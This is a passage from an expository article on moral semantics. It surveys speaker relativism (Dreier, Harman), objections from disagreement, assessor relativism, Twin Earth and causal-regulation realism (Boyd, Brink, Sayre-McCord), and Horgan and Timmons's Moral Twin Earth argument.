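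"Wrong" could work in the same way. Let f(s, w) be the property that "wrong" picks out when speaker s uses it to describe world w. If the word is rigid as each speaker uses it, changing w doesn't change the property, and if it is indexical, changing s can. A word can be both rigid and indexical.

### Dreier's speaker relativism

James Dreier defended an account of this kind, which he called speaker relativism, in *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990). He started from internalism, the thesis that nobody can accept a moral judgement without having a reason that motivates them. Dreier took this connection to be logical or conceptual, so he thought a theory of what it is to accept a moral claim must explain it. Speaker relativism explains it simply, because if "wrong" as you use it stands for a property you disapprove of, it is no accident that you are reluctant to do what you call wrong.

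Speaker relativism keeps the link between moral judgement and motivation that rigidifying gives up, because it connects each person's motives to that person's own judgements. People who enjoy cruelty do not call it "wrong", so their lack of reluctance to be cruel needs no explanation.

Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, sets out the simplest version, which he calls indexical relativism. The relevant feature of the context is the speaker's moral system, which determines what each moral word applies to in every possible world. In Dreier's example, a committed utilitarian named Alastair says that it is sometimes permissible to imprison an innocent person. Alastair is attributing to such acts the natural property of being among the options that produce the most happiness. Dreier thinks that Alastair's judgement is moral because of how he thinks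 about this property, which is not especially moral in itself. Similarly, if you say on a Tuesday that it rained yesterday, you state the same fact as someone who says it rained on Monday, and only your way of stating it is indexical.

To see what this implies about changes in values, suppose Rosa condemns only acts that cause needless suffering, while Karl condemns only breaking one's word. They agree about what happens to a cat when somebody torments it. The truth conditions of "cruelty for fun is wrong" are then as follows:

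- When Rosa says it, the sentence is true of a world if and only if cruelty for fun causes needless suffering there.
- When Karl says it, the sentence is true of a world if and only if cruelty for fun involves breaking one's word there.

If Rosa describes a world in which a drug has made her enjoy tormenting cats, her actual values still determine what "wrong" means, because she is speaking in the actual world. Her claim that cruelty for fun is wrong in the drugged world is true if and only if such cruelty causes needless suffering there, and it does. She can therefore truly say that cruelty would still be wrong if she came to love it. The drugged Rosa, speaking for herself, could also truly say that it is not wrong.

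This result depends on keeping Rosa's attitudes out of the content of what she says. If "wrong" meant "disapproved of by me", the word "me" would rigidly pick out Rosa, but her values could still vary between worlds. Since she does not disapprove of cruelty in the drugged world, her sentence would be false of that world. A suggestion by Richard Brandt, which Harman discusses in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), may face the same problem. Brandt proposed that by calling an act wrong I mean that I would feel obligated not to do it if I were normal, impartial and fully informed. Whether cruelty is wrong in the drugged world then depends on what Rosa would feel there if she met those conditions.

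### Harman's relativism

Gilbert Harman's relativism allows more freedom about whose values count. He compares moral words with "tall". George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, period. Similarly, an act may be right relative to one set of moral demands but not another. Harman's example is a man who tells a Christian that, as a Christian, he ought to turn the other cheek, and then adds that he himself proposes to strike back.

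The man is relying on a morality he doesn't accept. The simplest form of speaker relativism can't account for this, because it holds that the speaker's own moral system always determines the content of his moral claims. Harman can account for it easily, but then the link between moral judgement and motivation is weaker, since the man can judge that a Christian ought to do something without being at all inclined to do it himself.

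In Harman's version of the view, "ought" is a relation between an agent, an action, certain considerations and the motivating attitudes that the speaker shares with the intended audience (Brogaard 2008, *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*). If I tell you that Jane ought to return a book, I mean that the best reasons support her returning it, given that she promised to and given the attitudes you and I share.

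Harman also distinguishes this claim about the meaning of moral judgements from the claim that conflicting judgements about a single case can both be right. He is inclined to accept both claims, but neither follows from the other. Speaker relativism implies that Rosa's "cruelty for fun is wrong" and Karl's "cruelty for fun is not wrong" can both be true, but seemingly only because, on that account, the two sentences don't conflict.

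### The disagreement objection

Most people who overheard Rosa and Karl would say that they disagree about cruelty. The main objection to indexical accounts is that they cannot explain this:

1. When Rosa says "cruelty for fun is wrong" and Karl says "cruelty for fun is not wrong", they disagree.
2. They disagree only if what Rosa says and what Karl says cannot both be true.
3. If speaker relativism is correct, Rosa says that cruelty for fun causes needless suffering, and Karl says that it does not involve breaking one's word.
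4. Both of those things can be true.
5. Therefore speaker relativism is not correct.

Dreier, who finds the objection in G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912), compares the exchange with an ordinary use of indexicals. If Alastair says "I live in Colorado" and Dreier says "I do not live in Colorado", nobody thinks they disagree.

A. J. Ayer denied the first premise. He pointed out that if moral judgements report the speaker's approval, a man who calls thrift a virtue and another who calls it a vice may both be saying something true. Ayer rejected that theory because he thought moral sentences express feelings and are neither true nor false. But his own view also seemed to leave the two men with nothing to dispute, and he accepted the paradoxical conclusion that people never really dispute about questions of value. Few philosophers have followed him. Dreier thinks it implausible that people who intend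 to disagree about a moral question could fail to do so.

Brogaard describes another way in which "wrong" seems unlike an indexical or a word such as "tall". In her example, John once thought female infibulation was wrong but changes his mind after visiting a country where it is routine. When Mary reminds him of what he used to say, he replies that he was mistaken, not that he was right at the time because his standards were different. By contrast, someone who calls Michael Jordan tall for a man, and later says he isn't tall for a professional basketball player, has nothing to take back.

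Mary can also report that John now believes infibulation isn't wrong, though she thinks it is. If "wrong" in her report meant "wrong by my standards", she would be attributing to John a belief about her standards, which he may know nothing about. If Rosa says "my moral standards are correct", a contextual account seems to make her sentence true in every possible circumstance. It is hard to see how she could then express serious doubt about her own values.

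Speaker relativists also have to state their view carefully. Rosa can say that Karl's sentence is true, just as she can when he says "I am hungry". But she can't infer that cruelty is not wrong, any more than she can infer that she is hungry. She has to describe Karl's sentence without using "wrong" as he does.

### Conflict of attitude

Charles Stevenson replied to the disagreement objection by arguing that people can disagree without making claims that cannot both be true. If one friend says "Let's go to the cinema tonight" and another says "No, let's go to the symphony", they disagree even though neither has said anything true or false. Stevenson thought moral disagreements were conflicts of attitude like this one. He took them to support expressivism, the view that moral sentences primarily express attitudes or plans and do not describe a property.

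A speaker relativist can borrow Stevenson's explanation without accepting expressivism. Dreier suggests that speakers might need certain attitudes to use moral sentences sincerely. If Rosa called cruelty wrong, she would describe cruelty and also show that she is against it. Her claim would be compatible with Karl's, but their attitudes would clash. Expressivists also face a well-known difficulty in explaining what "wrong" means in "if cruelty is wrong, bullfighting is wrong", which a person can say without being against anything. The relativist avoids this difficulty because, on an indexical account, "wrong" stands for a property there as it does anywhere else.

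But people's attitudes often differ without any disagreement, so the relativist still needs to say when attitudes conflict. One suggestion is that attitudes conflict when they lead people to get in each other's way. This works if you want to spend our money on saving whales and I want to spend it on something else. In Dreier's counterexample, we both have headaches and only one dose of painkiller is left. You think people ought to put up with the pain, and I think they ought to take medicine. We disagree, but if we each follow our own principle, you leave the painkiller for me. If we had agreed that each of us ought to take it, we would have got in each other's way.

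It is also unclear which attitude Karl expresses by saying that cruelty is *not* wrong, since he may think it permissible without being in favour of it. Dreier illustrates the problem with Judith, who may think that you ought to write an invitation by hand, that you ought not to, or that it is optional. A plan to write by hand matches the first opinion and a plan not to matches the second, but no plan obviously matches the third. Being undecided doesn't match the third opinion either, because someone undecided can settle on a plan without changing her mind, whereas someone who thinks handwriting optional has to change her mind before she can think it required.

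Dreier tentatively proposes that moral judgements express preferences or something similar. A person can be indifferent between two options as a matter of settled opinion, so indifference might be the attitude of someone who thinks either option permissible. He adds that I disagree with your attitude if I would have to change my mind to adopt it. This seems to cover Rosa and Karl, but it also seems to cover two diners, one who prefers soup and one who prefers salad, and we would ordinarily say that they just have different tastes. Even if the proposal can be refined to exclude the diners, Rosa, who probably thought that what Karl said was false, will have to admit that it is true while still opposing the attitude behind it.

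### Disputes about how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, offer a more general reason to reject the second premise, which is that people can really disagree even when what they literally say is compatible. Suppose one person says that a helium nucleus contains one proton and another replies that it contains two. On a common account of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both statements are literally true. The speakers still disagree, because each conveys that the number given is exact.

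Plunkett and Sundell think that many disputes about values are metalinguistic negotiations, in which people use a word in different ways and so press for their own way of using it. For example, Oscar and Callie taste the same chili, and he calls it spicy while she says it isn't. They both know what it tastes like, and perhaps no prior fact settles how hot a dish must be to count as spicy in their kitchen. But if they agree to call it spicy, they will probably stop adding spice. Similarly, callers to a sports programme may know everything about the racehorse Secretariat's victories and still argue about whether he was an athlete, because they disagree about whether a horse belongs on a list of the century's greatest athletes.

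Suppose one official defines torture as inflicting severe suffering to obtain information or to punish, and another restricts it to pain as severe as that of death or organ failure. They may disagree about whether waterboarding is torture even though each is right by his own definition. They still have something to argue about, because the definition they adopt will affect how interrogators treat prisoners. Plunkett and Sundell extend the analysis to moral disputes, including disputes between people from different planets. On this analysis, Rosa and Karl are arguing about which property the word "wrong" should stand for, given that people use the word in deciding whom to blame and how to live.

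Rosa may protest that she was talking about cats, not about a word. Plunkett and Sundell reply by distinguishing the immediate topic of a dispute from people's reasons for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Likewise, Rosa may argue about the use of "wrong" because she cares about cats. If she insists that this misdescribes her dispute with Karl, Plunkett and Sundell can answer that ordinary speakers are often mistaken about how their own language works.

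The reply is harder to apply to our most basic normative words. Rosa and Karl are supposedly arguing about how people *should* use "wrong". If "should" is also indexical, Rosa may be saying that her usage fits her values, and Karl that his fits his. Their claims would again be compatible, and a further negotiation about "should" would raise the same problem. Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that words such as "right" and "good" seem the most resistant to their analysis, but they hold that even there the disagreement objection needs further argument to succeed. Their account of disagreement allows for conflicts between plans as well as between beliefs. A thoroughgoing relativist could therefore say that Rosa and Karl have incompatible plans for using "wrong", but would then need an account of conflicting attitudes after all.

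### A standard that a group shares

Another reply is that moral words refer to values the speakers share. Dreier phones his wife about a missing tax form. She says "it's not here", and he concludes that it must be here, where he is. They don't disagree, because "here" refers to a different place for each of them. But if they were searching the same room, "here" would refer to that room for both of them, and they could disagree about whether the form was in it. Likewise, if "wrong" refers to a standard that Rosa and Karl share, they can disagree about what the standard implies.

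The "we" in David Lewis's dispositional theory is a flexible version of this idea. *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law* (Marques 2019) quotes him as saying that when he calls something a value, he means that all mankind are disposed to value it, or failing that, nearly everyone nowadays, or at least he and his listener, or at any rate he himself. He calls this meaning "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise".

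Marques also reports a dilemma that Andy Egan raised for this sort of view in 2012. If "we" includes everyone, there may be no values, because there may be nothing that everyone would be disposed to value. If "we" includes only people who agree, people in different groups will be talking about different things, and the disagreement objection returns. Egan insists that when one person calls something a value and another denies it, this should count as a disagreement.

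Even a small group with every incentive to agree may lack a shared standard. Marques discusses *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case about Elmer Palmer, who had killed his grandfather to inherit his estate. Judge Gray thought that the law consisted of the statute as written, which made no exception for murderers. Judge Earl thought that the law included what the legislators must have intended, and that they could not have meant murderers to inherit. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that if each judge's own criteria settled what he meant by "law", the two were talking past each other, like people who argue about banks when one means savings banks and the other means riverbanks. Dworkin thought the judges were plainly not doing that.

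As Brogaard observes, if Rosa and Karl accept the same moral code, any genuine disagreement between them must be about non-moral facts. If the group's standard settles what "wrong" means, a reformer who opposes her society's whole way of thinking would also seem to be saying something false whenever she called its practices wrong. Lewis could answer that she may be right about what the others would value if they imagined things more fully, but this doesn't help if she knows that they would still value what they value now. Her judgements about wrongness also may not motivate her, which weakens the connection between moral judgement and motivation that made speaker relativism attractive.

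Marques accepts that people in different groups may attribute different properties to things when they use a word such as "beautiful". She argues that they also imply that they have certain attitudes, which can conflict. Her reply therefore combines a shared standard with something like Stevenson's explanation.

### Truth relative to an assessor

Max Kölbel, John MacFarlane and Egan have developed a different kind of relativism, in which people with different values can accept and reject the same claim. In MacFarlane's version, Rosa and Karl mean the same thing by "wrong", and one asserts what the other denies. But the truth of the claim depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it, just as everyone agrees that it depends on which possible world is in question. Rosa and Karl can therefore each say, by their own standards, that the other's claim is false.

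Dreier notes that neither MacFarlane nor Egan endorses this as an account of moral language, but Brogaard shows how well it would fit the way people talk. Someone whose values have changed assesses her old claims by her new standards, so she can say "I was mistaken" without implying that the word's meaning has changed. The view also passes the change-of-values test. When Rosa considers the drugged world, she assesses cruelty there by her own standards and finds it wrong. If she later took the drug, she would assess both worlds by her new standards and find cruelty permissible in both.

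But accepting something that someone else rejects is not enough for disagreement. MacFarlane himself gives the example of "Joe is sitting", treated as something that can be true at one time and false at another. If you accept it at two o'clock and I reject it at three, we don't disagree, because you were concerned with whether Joe was sitting at two and I with whether he was sitting at three. Ragnar Francén, whom Dreier quotes, argues similarly against Kölbel that if Rosa's judgement concerns her moral perspective and Karl's concerns his, they may agree about what each perspective implies.

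MacFarlane therefore adds that two people disagree, as assessed from a given context, only if their judgements cannot both be accurate as assessed from that context. Dreier objects that we could define accuracy this way for "nearby" too. When Egan was in Canberra, he judged that Sydney was nearby. Assessed from America, his judgement would be inaccurate, yet an American who judges that Sydney is not nearby doesn't disagree with him. The relativist has to say that we don't treat "nearby" this way and explain why we do treat moral words this way.

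MacFarlane's explanation is that controversy is uncomfortable, so treating our differences as disagreements encourages us to align our attitudes. Dreier thinks this is backwards, since I will feel challenged by your attitude only if I already think we disagree. He imagines a game in which a person with a headache announces "it is throbby in here" and a person without one challenges the announcement. They could follow all the rules for making and challenging assertions, but they wouldn't be disagreeing about anything.

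Dreier also shows that the formal difference between the theories is slight. Speaker relativists, relativists about truth and Allan Gibbard, a leading expressivist, all assign to "cruelty is wrong" something that yields an ordinary factual claim once we supply a set of values or plans. Relativists about truth call it the sentence's content, while speaker relativists call it the character. The choice of name can't by itself explain why Rosa and Karl disagree, so the objection that seemed specific to indexical accounts is a problem for the others too. Dreier concedes that there may be no solution. When we hear two people as disagreeing, we may already be assuming that they are talking about a fact that doesn't depend on either's outlook. If so, neither relativists nor expressivists can explain why we hear them as disagreeing.

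## Moral words as names for natural properties

Eighteenth-century chemists disagreed about whether water was an element or a compound. They had no agreed definition of water, but they were talking about the same liquid, so they could not all be right. Some philosophers believe that moral disagreement works the same way. On their view, "wrong" names a property that acts have regardless of what anyone thinks of them. So when Rosa condemns needless suffering and Karl condemns only broken promises, they hold conflicting opinions about the same property.

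Defenders of this view have to explain how people can name a property that they cannot define and may seriously misunderstand. They take their explanation from Kripke's and Hilary Putnam's work on words for substances.

### Water on Twin Earth

Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) describes an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid its English speakers call "water" falls as rain, fills lakes and quenches thirst, but it is not H₂O. Putnam abbreviates its long chemical formula to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell the two liquids apart without a laboratory.

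Putnam then asks us to go back to about 1750, when nobody on either planet knew what the local liquid was made of. As Geirsson relates, he imagines a typical inhabitant of Earth called Oscar and an exact duplicate of him on Twin Earth. The two have the same feelings, the same inner monologue and matching beliefs about their local liquids. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his duplicate's refers to XYZ. Since nothing in their heads accounts for the difference, it must come from the liquids around them. This is an argument for semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind.

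As we use the word, there is no water on Twin Earth, only a liquid that resembles it, XYZ. But when people there say "the lakes are full of water", they speak truly, because their word stands for XYZ. Putnam supposes that visitors from Earth would at first think the two words meant the same thing, and would correct themselves after analysing the liquid.

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, observes that any two samples of liquid belong to many kinds at once. Both may be drinkable, for example, or somebody may have collected both in a bucket. Being surrounded by a liquid is therefore not quite enough to determine what a word refers to. "Water" names the kind that chemists recognise because we use the word on the assumption that the samples share an underlying nature that science can discover.

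If "water" and "H₂O" both rigidly designate the same substance, water is H₂O in every possible world, even those where it is green. People could learn that water is H₂O only by experiment, not by reflecting on the meaning of "water". Philosophers call such truths necessary a posteriori, in contrast to the contingent a priori truth about the metre stick.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness is not a natural property. Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "what we desire to desire", which is close to Lewis's account of value. We can understand this proposal perfectly well and still sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good. Moore thought the same would happen with any other definition. His argument runs roughly as follows:

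1. If "good" expressed the same concept as some description of a natural property, anyone who understood both would see at once that whatever fits the description is good.
2. For every such description, people who understand it can still sensibly ask whether what fits it is good.
3. So "good" does not express the same concept as any description of a natural property.
4. Expressions for different concepts refer to different properties.
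5. Therefore goodness is not a natural property.

Moore concluded that "good" refers to a simple, non-natural property that nobody can define. Other philosophers accepted that "good" has no definition but found such a property too mysterious to believe in. Many of them turned to expressivism, although Moore had meant his argument to support a kind of moral fact.

The example of water undermines step 4. People who understood the word "water" could not tell without research whether water was H₂O. The concepts of water and H₂O are different, but they refer to the same substance. In the same way, "good" might name a natural property even though someone who fully understands the word can wonder whether things with that property are good.

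Sayre-McCord points out that Kripke and Putnam argued much as Moore did. They observed that we can sensibly ask whether gold is really yellow and heavy, and might even discover that it isn't, so we don't pick out gold by that description. Moore had noticed something similar about "good", but he assumed that a word can refer to a property only by expressing a concept, so he never considered that our interactions with good things might give the word its reference.

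This reply answers Moore's objection but does not show that goodness is a natural property. Someone who thinks goodness is pleasure would still need evidence, as the chemists did. They would also have to explain what connects the word "good" to pleasure rather than to one of the many other things that good acts and people have in common.

### Boyd's cluster of human goods

Richard Boyd proposed such a connection. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, defends the view that moral statements are true or false, that their truth is largely independent of our moral opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning is a fairly reliable way of discovering it. He relies on a relation between words and properties called causal regulation. Let t be a term and k a kind or property. Then, roughly,

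t refers to k if and only if there are causal mechanisms that tend, over time, to make what people say using t approximately true of k.

Familiar mechanisms connect the word "water" to H₂O. People can usually recognise water when they see it, they teach their children true things about it, and they listen to those who know more. Anyone who claims that water burns will soon have reason to retract the claim. As a result, what people say using "water" tends to become truer of H₂O over the years, which is why the word refers to H₂O.

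The mechanisms need not work perfectly, and early users of a word can be badly wrong. Boyd remarks that the seventeenth-century theory that matter consists of tiny corpuscles was quite far from the truth but near enough for chemists to improve on it. He thinks moral beliefs, too, must have started out near enough to the truth for further reasoning to improve them.

The property that regulates a word may also be much less tidy than H₂O. Boyd's example is health. A healthy person usually has several characteristics, such as a good appetite, energy and resistance to infection. These tend to occur together because each helps to maintain the others, or because the same bodily processes maintain them all. Boyd calls a group of properties related in this way a homeostatic cluster. Doctors have to discover which characteristics belong to the cluster, because we can't settle that in advance by definition.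 When someone has some of the characteristics but not others, there may be no fact about whether she is healthy. Boyd thinks it would be a mistake to draw a sharp line in such cases, because it would not correspond to any real division.

Boyd suggests that moral goodness is a cluster of this sort. Human beings have physical and medical needs, and they probably also need love and friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art, intellectual activity and physical recreation. In moderation, the things that satisfy these needs support one another. He thinks certain social arrangements, such as mutual respect, political democracy, rules of courtesy and access to education, help hold them together. An act or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these human goods or strengthens whatever keeps them in balance. Boyd compares the morally concerned person to a car designer, who has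 to balance economy, performance and comfort but may also invent something that allows more of all three.

On this account, people have to learn from experience what goodness consists in. Boyd thinks that nobody could have understood how democracy contributes to the human good until some limited democracies existed, and that the first democratic experiments helped people see the peculiar evil of slavery. He expects some moral questions to have no answer, for the same reason that some questions about health have none.

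Boyd's theory easily explains Rosa and Karl's disagreement. They apply different tests for wrongness, but they learnt the word in the same community, and the same property may regulate its use there. If so, at least one of them is mistaken. Unlike speaker relativism, however, the theory does not guarantee that moral judgements motivate the people who make them, since someone could know exactly which acts promote the human good and not care about doing them.

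### Whether regulation makes "good" rigid

According to Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, Boyd considers moral words rigid designators because he treats them like words for natural kinds. On this view, causal relations between our talk and our surroundings determine which property "good" names, and we then use the word to talk about that property in any possible world. In the notation we used for "wrong", the function f yields the same property for every w.

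Which things have the property can still vary from one world to another. Boyd notes that when something has only some of the properties in a cluster, whether it belongs to the kind may depend on how the underlying mechanisms work in that world. For example, a custom of blunt criticism might strengthen friendships in one world and ruin them in another. The custom could then be good in the first world and bad in the second, even though "good" names the same property in both.

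Geirsson denies that Boyd can claim moral terms are rigid, because he thinks that how a thing looks and behaves usually regulates our use of the word for it. As we saw with "water", a word regulated in this way can still be rigid, since regulation in the actual world may permanently settle what the word names. But one example Geirsson takes from Kripke is harder to answer. If explorers found animals that looked just like tigers but turned out to be reptiles, Geirsson argues, Boyd would have to call them tigers.

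The reptiles would live in our own world, so they might well affect what we say about tigers. But Boyd's condition concerns what tends to become approximately true over time. Zoologists say that tigers are mammals, suckle their cubs and are closely related to lions, which is true of the familiar striped cats and false of the reptiles. Stripes help people recognise tigers in easy cases, but it doesn't follow that "tiger" names whatever has stripes.

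Geirsson also objects to relying on regulation in the actual world. Imagine a possible world exactly like ours, water included. If "water" means "whatever regulates our use of this word in the actual world", then Oscar's thought that water quenches thirst is partly about our world, and his duplicate's thought is partly about the other one. They would be thinking different things, which is hard to believe. But this follows only if regulation is part of the word's *meaning*. Regulation could instead fix the word's reference, as the stick in Paris does for "metre". Sayre-McCord says that such theories of reference are not definitions, and that a person can use "water" competently without believing them.

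### Brink's version and a theistic one

David Brink was sympathetic to Boyd's approach but worried that it might make the wrong kind of evidence relevant. If the reference of "good" depended on a causal chain back to its first users, we could settle a moral dispute by researching what those people had in mind, whereas Brink thought we should settle it by moral reasoning. Boyd emphasises the continuing regulation of a word more than its origin, but Brink's proposal gives moral reasoning a more direct role in fixing reference.

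In the version Geirsson quotes from 2001, a natural property N regulates a speaker's use of a moral term if, were his beliefs in "dialectical equilibrium", his use of the term would depend on his belief that something is N. People reach this equilibrium by testing their principles against their judgements about real and imaginary cases, and adjusting both until they fit. Suppose Karl now calls only broken promises wrong. After considering various cases, he may find that he objects to breaking a promise only when somebody suffers by it, and that he objects just as much to other ways of causing suffering. If so, his word "wrong" already refers to causing suffering, although he has not yet realised it.

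Geirsson objects that believing something to be N does not make it N. People might have coherent but false beliefs that a counterfeit metal has atomic number 79, and he thinks Brink's theory would then make "gold" refer to the counterfeit. But if their use of the word depends on the belief that a thing has atomic number 79, the property that regulates their use is *having atomic number 79*, so they refer to gold and misapply the word to the counterfeit. His stronger objection is that people talked about water for centuries without any beliefs about hydrogen, so Brink's condition cannot explain how they referred to H₂O. This objection matters less in ethics if people already have beliefs about the relevant property, such as causing suffering, than if goodness is a complicated cluster that nobody has yet described.

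Brink's condition also applies to individual speakers. If Karl would still care only about promises after all this reflection, "wrong" might name one property when he uses it and another when Rosa does. They would then be in the same position as they are under speaker relativism.

We can't tell from Boyd's condition or Brink's which property moral words name. Boyd says he is not trying to defend his cluster of human goods against other plausible moral views, and he expects that people who hold those views could use the same theory of reference. In *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again* (1979), Robert Adams had already used a similar theory to identify wrongness with the property of being contrary to the commands of a loving God. He did not claim that "wrong" means this, since atheists understand the word. He thought that understanding the word gives us a rough idea of the part wrongness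 plays in our lives, for instance that it gives us a reason to oppose an act, but that we have to discover its nature. On his view, the identity is necessary but not a priori, like the identity of water with H₂O.

If Adams is right, the drug does not make cruelty permissible, because it does not change what God commands. Adams specifies a loving God, so disobeying a cruel god would not be wrong. Wrongness would still depend on God's will, so Socrates could put his question to Adams too. If the identity is necessary, nothing is wrong in a world without a loving God. An atheist who finds that unacceptable can still treat "wrong" like "water" and look for another property for it to name.

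### What happens to the drugged people's word

On Boyd's theory, we can describe the drugged world without changing what "good" refers to. The drug alters what people approve of, but not what they need or what keeps their friendships going. If cruelty for fun leaves needs unmet and damages friendships in our world, it does the same in the drugged one. So it is just as bad there, and the people who approve of it are wrong to do so.

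Most of us wanted this verdict, but Boyd's reasons for it may not satisfy us. His list contains only human goods, so a tormented cat's pain seems to matter only for its effects on people. Someone who thinks the pain itself makes the act wrong could add the good of animals to the cluster, and the theory of reference would allow it. The verdict also holds only if the drug doesn't change human needs. A stronger drug might make people wretched and quarrelsome unless they were cruel to something. "Good" would still name the same property, but some cruelty might then promote it. On Boyd's view, goodness still depends on our psychology, even though it is largely independent of our moral opinions.

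On the morning after the drugged people drink the water, their own word "wrong" has the same history as ours, and they still use it for theft and fraud. It is reasonable to think that the old property still regulates the word, so they are saying something false in their own language when they say "cruelty is not wrong". But if another property gradually came to regulate their use of the word over several generations, the word would eventually refer to that property, and the same sentence might become true without contradicting anything we say.

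That would not make morality a matter of opinion in the new language. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, quotes Boyd's remark that the subject matter of moral inquiry in each such community would be "theory-and-belief-independent". The drugged people's attitudes would help explain why their word came to stand for a new property, but an act would not have that property just because they thought it did.

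Sharon Street objects that, if two communities use "good" for different properties, no standard independent of all their attitudes determines whose sense is better. Timothy Williamson replies in *Good as Usual* (2025) that both communities may still be stating truths that don't depend on anybody's mind. Clarke-Doane agrees but thinks this leaves open the practical question of what to do, because one community will do what the other avoids. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raise a different objection, that we would naturally hear the two communities as disagreeing, which they should not be able to do if their words refer to different things.

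### Hidden natures and experts

Sayre-McCord concludes that moral words resemble natural kind terms in some ways but are not natural kind terms, because no scientist has the authority over "good" that chemists have over "water". If a chemist tells us that a clear liquid is not water, we stop calling it "water". But if psychologists discovered that everything that had ever shaped our use of "good" was pleasant, we would not have to conclude that goodness is pleasure. Similarly, all the samples that shaped our use of "water" might have been of a sort that is liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, but "water" does not name whatever is liquid at that temperature, because that is the wrong sort of kind for the word to name. Sayre-McCord thinks that a kind that matters only to psychologists may likewise be the wrong sort for "good".

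He proposes that "good" is a moral kind term. It refers to whatever kind the best moral theory would recognise in the things that regulate our use of the word. Those things may have nothing in common that would interest a natural scientist, provided they are alike from the moral point of view. His proposal allows goodness to be a natural property but doesn't require it.

One might still object that people do not defer to moral experts as they defer to chemists. Sayre-McCord regards this as a difference of degree, which arises because we are less willing to admit that others know more than we do about morality. His argument depends on our not treating our present opinions as final. Utilitarians, egalitarians and followers of John Rawls apply different tests for justice, and each group usually offers its test as an account of what all of them have been talking about. People also change their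 minds about justice without thinking that they have started to talk about something else.

Boyd can reply that his condition does not require deference to experts, though he lists it among the mechanisms that typically regulate a word. He would also resist a sharp contrast between science and moral theory. He thinks that people in both revise general principles and particular judgements in light of each other, and that discoveries in history or economics can teach us something about the human good. But he wants moral goodness to be a property that figures in causal explanations, whereas Sayre-McCord thinks our moral theory should determine how much that matters.

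Geirsson questions how moral words could have acquired a reference. Our ancestors could point to some water and use the word for anything of the same kind. We have no comparable way of picking out a cluster of moral properties and recognising it again, and for all we know there is no such cluster. "Good" might be like "phlogiston", a word that chemists once used for a substance that turned out not to exist. Boyd could answer that nobody had to pick out health and name it, because a word can acquire its reference gradually as people learn. But this answer assumes that there is something for them to learn about. Sayre-McCord accepts the risk that some moral words refer to nothing. On his account, Jeremy Bentham might have been right to call talk of rights "nonsense upon stilts".

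If moral words are moral kind terms, it is harder to say when the drugged people have changed the subject. A community's word still names wrongness if wrongness regulates its use, even if ideology or self-interest leads people to misapply it. The drugged people could therefore be talking about wrongness and making a terrible mistake about cruelty. But if they came to use "wrong" only for whatever broke the local rules, however unjust the rules were, Sayre-McCord would say they were no longer talking about wrongness, even if the word still guided what they did. To tell which had happened, we would need to know what wrongness is, and so would already need to have answered the moral question that divides us from them.

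## The Moral Twin Earth argument

R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952) describes a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals whose most general word of praise happens to be "good". The missionary applies the word to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. Hare thought the two sides could still discuss morals easily, and would disagree, because each would understand that the other was commending the people it called good. If "good" only described people, the missionary's word might mean something like "never kills anyone" and the cannibals' word something like "brings in plenty of scalps", and both sides could be right without disagreeing.

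Hare concluded that "good" means the same in both languages, and that its meaning is mainly the attitude people use it to express. Plunkett and Sundell observe that he starts from the fact that two people disagree and infers that they mean the same thing by their words. They describe this as a common type of argument in metaethics.

Hare's story is evidence against the view that people define "good" by describing what they admire. But Boyd's theory doesn't require a definition, since it holds that "good" names whatever property causally regulates our use of the word. In a series of papers beginning in 1991, Horgan and Timmons adapted Hare's argument to theories like Boyd's. In *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, McPherson counts their argument and the open question argument as the two most influential semantic challenges to the view that there are normative facts.

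### The two planets

Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth. Its English speakers use "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to assess people, actions and institutions and to reason about well-being. They are normally inclined to do what they call "right", and they usually treat whether an act is right as the most important consideration in deciding what to do. Visitors from Earth would readily translate these words as moral words.

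The visitors would eventually notice that the twins make different judgements. Horgan and Timmons suppose that a consequentialist property, such as producing the most happiness overall, regulates "good" on Earth. A deontological property, such as conforming to a rule one could will everybody to follow, regulates it on the twin planet. Geirsson reports that Horgan and Timmons attribute the difference partly to temperament, since the twins may feel guilt more often and more intensely than we do, and sympathy less. The two properties often, but not always, belong to the same acts. If somebody could save many lives by killing an innocent person, a visitor from Earth would say it would be good to do it, and a twin would say it would not.

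The argument against Boyd then runs as follows:

1. If causal regulation settles what moral words refer to, "good" refers to one property on Earth and to a different one on Moral Twin Earth.
2. If "good" refers to different properties on the two planets, the visitor and the twin do not really disagree.
3. The visitor and the twin do really disagree.
4. Therefore causal regulation does not settle what moral words refer to.

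Our reaction to the story is the evidence that they disagree. Putnam's visitors settle any apparent quarrel about whether XYZ is water by concluding that the locals use "water" for something else. Few people want to resolve the moral case that way. Horgan and Timmons think competent speakers have an intuitive mastery of the rules of their language, so they take this contrast as evidence that "good" does not work like "water".

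The argument does not show that "good" is non-rigid. On Boyd's theory, our word and the twins' word each refer to the same property in every world their speakers describe. The trouble is that the twins' word refers to a different property from ours. The argument therefore bears on whether the drugged people's word "wrong" would mean what ours does, and not directly on whether cruelty would still be wrong in their world. If we want to say that people whose values have moved far from ours are mistaken about wrongness, and not just talking about something else, we need an account on which their word still refers to wrongness.

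### A recipe for other theories

Horgan and Timmons think their story can be adapted to work against almost any naturalist version of moral realism. The critic first asks what, according to the theory, gives moral words their reference, then imagines a community much like ours except that the same mechanism makes its moral words refer to a different property.

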